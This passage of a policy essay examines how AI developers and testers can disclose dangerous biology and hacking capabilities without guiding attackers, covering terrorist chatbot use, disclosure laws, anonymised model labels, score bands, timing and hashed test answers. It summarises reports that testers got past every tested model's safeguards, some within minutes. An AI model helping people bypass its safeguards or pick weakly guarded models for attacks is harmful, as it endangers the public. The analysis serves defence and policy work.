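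Rueben Dass, who studies terrorism at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told DW that would-be attackers can fairly easily find information about bombs elsewhere on the internet. He expects more attacks to involve AI in some way, but doesn't think AI alone will make them succeed or greatly increase their number. Ingram cites the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which similarly argues that violence is hard and that amateurs fail because of stress, poor preparation, lack of money or having nobody they can trust.

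Groups may also have reasons not to want the worst weapons. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) notes that terrorists with close ties to local people depend on them for recruits, resources and legitimacy, and could lose that support if they kill indiscriminately. That risk constrains an organisation such as Boko Haram more than a lone attacker with no supporters.

Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism agrees that a determined person will eventually find most information. He worries more about speed and ease, and about the difference between having a bomb-making manual and having a coach. Juelich's interviews support this concern about coaching, because the former members valued asking specific questions and getting step-by-step answers. Any capable chatbot offers that, so a group that wants a coach has little reason to study danger rankings.

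Juelich and Rebecca Hersman, the former US defence official, told the Washington Examiner that terrorists mainly use AI for practical help with operations. Juelich thinks public discussion focuses too much on chemical and biological catastrophes. If they are right, most threshold announcements describe abilities that most violent groups aren't trying to use. That would make the announcements less dangerous, but also less useful to the police.

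However, not all groups are cautious. Boko Haram kept practising a stunt from a film while 18 of its fighters died. A pragmatic group can also change its mind when it has good reason to think a new method works, and a statement from the model's developer might be such a reason. The sceptics' evidence is mostly about what groups did with models from 2025 or earlier, before Anthropic said one of its models could provide significant uplift for biological weapons.

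In October 2026 Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* by Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, including Juelich. They study how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack, and make nine falsifiable predictions about how the first one may happen. Distributors matter here because an attacker's choice depends on which models other people have made easy to get. The predictions aren't evidence of how attackers choose models now, but researchers can check them against a real attack if one occurs.

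### What missing evidence can tell us

No one in the cases above cites a developer's warning or a published test result. Warnings and test results could still have influenced some attackers, because people rarely write down where they got an idea, and many couldn't say. Zawahiri did write down where he got an idea, but his letter became public only by luck.

The lack of published cases that mention a warning is stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one. Suppose there were 30 cases of AI-assisted violence, and investigators found and published the source of the attacker's idea in one case out of ten. If warnings had inspired three of the 30, there would still be about a 73% chance that no published case mentioned a warning. If warnings had inspired 15, that chance would fall to about 21%. The lack of such cases is therefore fairly good evidence against the claim that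 warnings inspire half of AI-assisted attacks, but very weak evidence against the claim that they inspire a tenth. Someone who initially thought zero and three were equally likely should now be only about 58% confident in zero.

We can conclude even less from the lack of evidence for biological weapons, because there are so few cases. A single capable group that took up the idea because of a warning could matter more than all 30 cases of ordinary violence, and it would have strong reasons to keep its plans secret.

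We know somewhat more about how people choose models. They or the researchers watching them have cited privacy, price, stolen access and refusals from another model, and familiarity is probably another reason. These reasons seem enough to explain most of the choices described here, but a published result could also have influenced some of them. For instance, an Islamic State trainer or whoever wrote a magazine's ranking could have read one and passed on the conclusion without mentioning the source.

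Better evidence may already exist, but Hersman points out that nobody has a safe way to combine the suspicious behaviour that AI companies see, the classified reports that intelligence agencies hold and the interviews that researchers such as Juelich collect. A provider can tell which model a suspect used and when. The police may have the suspect's browsing history, which could show whether he read a system card, a news story or neither before opening the chatbot.

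## Ways to announce a danger without advertising it

Developers and testers have to decide what to publish before anyone has collected that evidence. Saying nothing would leave DNA suppliers and software companies unprepared, and in some places the law now requires large developers to publish. But developers can change what an announcement contains, when it appears and who sees it first. Each of these changes also makes the announcement less useful to honest readers, and some of them protect less than they seem to.

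### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a disclosure law, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's briefing *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Its strictest rules apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. By the time they release a new model of this size, these companies must publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside testers took part.

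A risk counts as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. One example is a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. For hacking, the definition covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so it may not cover a model that only helps a human hacker.

The bill calls for summaries, not scores or rankings, and sets no particular standards for the summaries, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. A company can redact information to the extent needed to protect public safety, national security, its own cybersecurity or its trade secrets. It must say what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless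 they were reasonable and made in good faith.

New York's RAISE Act has almost the same rules on publication and redaction (New York State Senate, *Transparency requirements*, 2026), but they don't take effect until 1 January 2027. Another law firm's briefing, DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), puts the fines for missing or inaccurate reports at $1 million or more for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. It also warns that both state laws could be prime targets for the Trump administration, which wants federal rules to override state laws on AI development.

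The European Union relies on a voluntary code that helps companies show they are complying with its AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), companies publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce large-scale risks. They can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The EU's AI Office can ask for a detailed description of the tests and their results, so it can see much more than the public.

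The code also exempts some models from its publication requirement. According to the appendices in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, a model qualifies if it scores no higher than an already accepted model on tests of both general and dangerous abilities, and the company has no other reason to think it is riskier. This avoids some repetitive announcements that would give defenders little information. California, by contrast, requires a new summary for every new model of the size it covers.

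None of these rules requires a developer to publish an exact danger score beside its competitors' scores, so developers who publish one this way do so by choice.

### Hiding the models' names

Testers can make it much harder for attackers to use published results to choose a model by replacing the models' names with labels. In May 2024, the UK institute published results for five models already in public use, calling them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow (AISI, 2024). It sent each developer the detailed findings about its own model.

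Anonymity removes most of the pressure that naming a model puts on its developer. When testers asked harmful questions from a private set without using any tricks, the Green model complied with up to 28% of them. Customers would have wanted to know which product this was, but Green's users couldn't tell that the result was about their chatbot, and its developer never had to explain it in public. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that nobody knew the models' names or whether the institute had tested the latest versions.

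In this case the labels withheld little that would have helped attackers, who could have used any of the four models tested. All four complied with almost every question at least once in five attempts when the testers used simple techniques to get past the safeguards. Names are more useful to an attacker when models differ widely, as they did by the time of the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The Institute's testers needed about ten minutes to find a reliable way past one system's biology safeguards and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

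A label doesn't hide a model well if there are only a few models it could refer to. In 2024 there were few major AI companies, so anyone who followed the industry could have made a short list of candidates for the five colours. The AI Security Institute tested only 16 models in its first year, and it named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies it worked with. It also used the same colours in every chart, so a reader who identified Purple from one result would know all its other results too. Using new labels for each test would prevent this, but then readers couldn't see whether the most capable model was also the worst guarded.

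Release dates narrow the list further. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 systems. Its stated purpose isn't to compare particular models or developers, but many of its charts plot each model's score against its release date. If only one big company released a model in a given month, the date identifies the model almost as well as its name would. Next to the comparison of ten minutes and seven hours, the web version also names two companies that had added new safeguards, which gives readers another clue. The institute could have grouped results by half-year and published only averages, though that would have hidden some of the rapid changes it wanted to show.

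The AI Security Institute has since named models in some of its hacking results. In spring 2026 it named OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in a published evaluation, and in July it named the open-weight models in its comparison with closed ones. When so few companies make leading models, anonymous labels may hinder the public more than an attacker.

### Score bands

A developer could report that a model scored between 50% and 75% instead of publishing its exact score of 63%. This would hide some of the ranking of models from attackers, and many defenders would lose little. A DNA supplier, for example, would take the same precautions at 61% as at 64%.

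Reporting scores in bands protects least when one model is far ahead. Suppose five models score 58%, 61%, 63%, 64% and 81%. A band from 50% to 75% hides the order of the first four, whose differences may be due to chance anyway, but the fifth is alone in the band above. If the report names the models, an attacker can still tell which one scored highest.

Bands can also hide a steady rise. A developer's models could go from 51% to 74% over several releases without leaving the band. OpenAI's researchers raised the same cumulative problem about open-weight releases. A developer that sets the boundaries after seeing the scores can also choose them so that its own model falls in a less alarming band. It should publish the boundaries in advance and let outside testers see the exact scores. That would also partly answer Mowshowitz's complaint that Anthropic doesn't state how high a score would trigger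 its next threshold.

A developer could also report only the highest level of human skill at which its model usually succeeds. The trends report sorts hacking tasks into four such levels, from those a technical non-expert could do to those that need an expert with about ten years' experience, although it also gives success rates. Defenders would probably find a skill level easier to understand than a percentage, but so would everyone else, and "expert-level hacker" makes a better headline than a 63% success rate.

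### Waiting until the safeguards are running

A developer can wait to announce a dangerous ability until the model's safeguards are in place. Someone who reads the announcement and tries the model then encounters filters and monitoring. Anthropic announced its concerns about Claude Opus 4 on the day it released the model with stricter safeguards, whereas OpenAI warned about Astra before release. California law allows either approach, because it requires the public summary only when the company makes the model available to others.

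Waiting until release to warn people doesn't keep the warning from spreading the idea of using AI, and a reader may try that idea on another company's model. It also gives defenders less time. The trends report describes an "adaptation buffer", the period between defenders learning of an ability, or foreseeing it, and attackers being able to use it. AISI puts the lag for hacking at four to seven months. If a developer discovers the ability two months before release and warns people then, defenders have roughly six to nine months to prepare, instead of four to seven.

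Staff may also use a powerful model inside the company long before release, and during that time an insider could misuse it or a thief could steal it. California covers part of this period by requiring large developers to send the state confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public doesn't see the summaries, so it can't object to a risk the company is already taking.

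Safeguards may also fail even when they are running. By December 2025 the institute had found a general method of getting past the safeguards of every system it had tested. A developer that plans to wait before announcing a danger should first have outsiders attack its safeguards, and should publish roughly how long they held. Otherwise the safeguards could fail on the same day it announces the danger.

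### Telling governments first

The UK's AI Security Institute acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had mostly kept its results within government and the AI companies for its first two years. Anthropic and OpenAI also told the US government about their cryptographic discoveries before they told the public in December 2026. If a finding stays private, it gives attackers neither the idea nor help in choosing a model.

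But the public then has to trust officials to act, and the officials may not. CAISI's early results on DeepSeek's R1 stayed inside the government for months. Some agencies, such as the NSA, could also use the information themselves. And officials who do act may reveal the secret, because they have to tell thousands of organisations what to fix.

Rebecca Hersman, the former US defence official, has proposed a permanent fusion centre for this work, according to the Washington Examiner. Cleared officials and representatives of AI companies would share what they know about terrorists' use of AI there, while protecting classified intelligence and the companies' confidential data. The centre would assess how particular groups use AI or may try to, and would run classified evaluations of models. One of her reasons is that public disclosure could inadvertently help adversaries.

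A centre like this could also find out whether attackers read the announcements by comparing companies' records of suspicious users with intelligence about the same people. Testers could use real terrorist plans without publishing them.

The drawback is that few people could challenge the centre's conclusions. Outside scientists couldn't repeat a classified test, and the public might never hear that a company had disputed a bad result. The centre would also have trouble with the open-weight models that matter most for displacement. It could download and test a Chinese model, but the developer would be unlikely to get security clearance, so nobody who saw the findings could fix the problems. I expect the centre would work best alongside public testing, with a duty to publish a general account of its findings after a fixed period.

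From 2028, New York's financial regulator will similarly report each year on serious safety incidents at AI companies, in anonymised and combined form. It will also publish a list of the large developers registered with it, according to DWT. If the list is short and only one or two incidents occur, readers may be able to guess which company had them.

### Leaving out the domain

One option is to announce that a model has reached a dangerous level without saying whether the danger lies in biology, chemistry or hacking. This is the most direct way to avoid suggesting a particular kind of attack, but it is a bad warning because a hospital, a DNA supplier and a software company can't all prepare for an unspecified danger.

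The domain probably wouldn't stay secret either. Developers' policies list only a few domains, so even a random guess would often be right. Users would also soon notice which questions the model refused, as they would have with Fable 5's block on biology.

Withholding details within a domain is more practical. The trends report names broad fields such as virology but identifies some tasks only by letter or number, and it leaves out the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. Biosecurity officials still learn that models are improving in their field, but outside scientists can't check whether the hidden tasks were good ones.

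*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) is the most developed proposal for hiding part of a test. Experts write questions about a dangerous subject and run the answers through a hash function, which turns text into a code that nobody can practically reverse. An organiser discards the questions on which the experts disagree and publishes the rest with the coded answers. A developer can then code its own model's answers the same way and check whether they match. The developer learns how much the model knows without learning anything new about the subject itself.

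Someone could still guess answers and code each guess until one matches. Bricman therefore suggests a deliberately slow function that takes an ordinary processor core about a minute per guess. Trying 10,000 possible answers to one question would then take one core about a week, although a good language model could shorten this by putting the most likely answers first.

The questions remain readable, which creates an attention hazard because they show which subjects experts consider dangerous. Bricman thinks hiding the answers may increase this hazard through the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something makes people more eager to find it. Bostrom made much the same point about clumsy censorship. Besides would-be attackers, the coded answers could attract people who simply want to show that they can break the protection.

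Bricman gives no measurements to support this argument, and the example he quotes, Zawahiri's letter, is about open warnings rather than secrecy. But the public guessing about the unnamed algorithm in December 2026 suggests that the argument is plausible.

Bricman compares the test with a leak of millions of coded passwords, where each password gets little attention because nobody can attack them all. An organiser could similarly make the test less attractive to attackers by adding many harmless questions as false leads. That would make the score harder to interpret. If only 10% of the questions are dangerous, a model could score 90% and miss all of them, or score 10% by answering only those correctly. Bricman considers both cases extremely unlikely, which is right if models make mistakes at random. But a developer that removes dangerous knowledge from a model wants it to fail exactly those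 questions, so a high score could belong to a fairly safe model.

Developers could leave the same items out of every report, whether or not the model alarmed its testers, so that readers can't infer anything from a missing score. If a company usually publishes its biology scores and then one day replaces them with a note about public safety, readers can infer that the model's biology capabilities caused the concern. Redaction rules in California and New York make such a note hard to avoid, which is another reason to settle the format before a test produces a result the company wants to withhold. Developers couldn't easily add false leads to their announcements, because both states prohibit misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

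### Restrained wording

Wording mostly affects how far the idea spreads. The earlier coverage suggests some simple rules. Developers should say which people the model might help in the first sentence, not in a footnote as OpenAI did. They shouldn't name diseases or describe imaginary attackers. If they can't rule out a risk, they should say so as clearly in interviews as in their documents.

The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) shows that an announcement can have a dull tone. It calls one of the report's subjects "biology and chemistry assistance" and lists cutting through hype as one of the report's purposes. A would-be attacker would find little in the factsheet to act on.

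Restrained wording need not reduce accountability if the full report is still available, but it may reduce the public pressure that Ovadya and Whittlestone thought defences might need. The law also limits how restrained the wording can be, because a statement that makes a serious danger sound trivial could be misleading.

The greater difficulty is that reporters write the headlines. They can turn a careful sentence into an alarming one, and may even treat a very quiet release as something the company tried to hide. Developers could at least test their wording cheaply before they publish, by showing a different version to each of two groups of volunteers and asking whom the model could help and to do what.

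### Open-weight releases

A developer that finds a serious danger before it publishes a model's weights can delay the release, release a weaker version or keep the weights private. It may also be able to remove the danger through training. The AI Security Institute reports early evidence that removing certain harmful data during training can stop a model from learning dangerous abilities while keeping harmless ones, though it isn't clear how precisely this works.

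Once a downloadable model is released, its developer no longer has these choices. A public warning still helps hosting companies and businesses that use the model, but attackers can also learn from it about a weakness that the developer can't fix in every copy. A tester who finds something serious should therefore brief hosting companies, and the defenders who could block the attack, before publishing. The tester can then warn the public that the model needs extra precautions without showing how it compares with other downloadable models on biology tests.

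The law treats closed and open-weight models largely alike. SB 53 defines deployment to include letting others copy or modify a model, which appears to cover publishing the weights, so a large developer must publish its summary by the time it releases them. But it can publish both at the same time. That timing is tolerable for a closed model, because the company can withdraw the model if a reader spots a problem. For an open-weight model, the regulator would need the results several weeks earlier, while a warning could still change the decision to release it.

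Many important developers also haven't signed the European code. The list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) doesn't include Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Alibaba, all of which have released open-weight models. The AI Act still applies to models they offer in Europe, but they have to show that they comply in some other way.

### An invented announcement, rewritten

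Suppose a company has a closed model called Heron 4. Its safety policy has two risk levels for biology, and the upper one concerns help for people with basic laboratory training. A month before release, the company drafts this:

> Heron 4 is the strongest biology model we have tested. It scored 71% on our test of laboratory problem-solving, against 64% for its nearest rival and 55% for the best open-weight model. We name both in the full results. We cannot rule out that it could help someone with no scientific background make a biological weapon. We will release it next month with new safeguards.

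The draft suggests an attack to a wider group than the policy covers, and it sends anyone who dislikes safeguards to the best open-weight model. A safer version would appear on the day of release:

> Heron 4 is available from today. After testing, we cannot rule out that it has reached the upper biology level in our safety policy, which covers models that could help people with basic laboratory training. Our tests used written tasks, so they do not show whether anyone could carry out an attack. We therefore monitor its use and block high-risk requests, and an outside team has tested these protections. We briefed health agencies and DNA suppliers last month, and others who need the details can apply for them. To protect public safety, we leave out exact scores and comparisons with other models, as we do in all our reports.

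Different readers lose different things:

| Audience | What they lose |
|---|---|
| Potential attackers | The ranking, the name of the best open-weight model, and the suggestion that no training is needed |
| Health agencies and DNA suppliers | Nothing if the company briefed them; a month's warning if it overlooked them |
| Outside researchers | The scores they would need to follow progress and check the company's decision, unless it approves their application |
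| Business customers | A comparison with rival products, and a month to plan for blocked requests |
| Rival developers | A score to beat, but also a hint that their own models may need stronger safeguards |
| Journalists and the public | A simple number, and a month in which to object to the release |

The rewrite does much more to keep attackers from learning which model to use than to keep them from getting the idea. A reporter could still write, with rough accuracy, that the company fears its new model will help people make biological weapons. The most serious drawback is the lost month, particularly for small DNA suppliers that nobody thought to brief. The company could reduce this problem by announcing earlier that it plans to release a model with stricter biology safeguards, without saying how the model performed.

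If Heron 4 were an open-weight model, the company couldn't honestly print the sentence about monitoring and blocking, because users could remove both. It would have to hold the briefings before deciding to publish the weights, and be willing to cancel the release if the people it briefed said they couldn't prepare in time.
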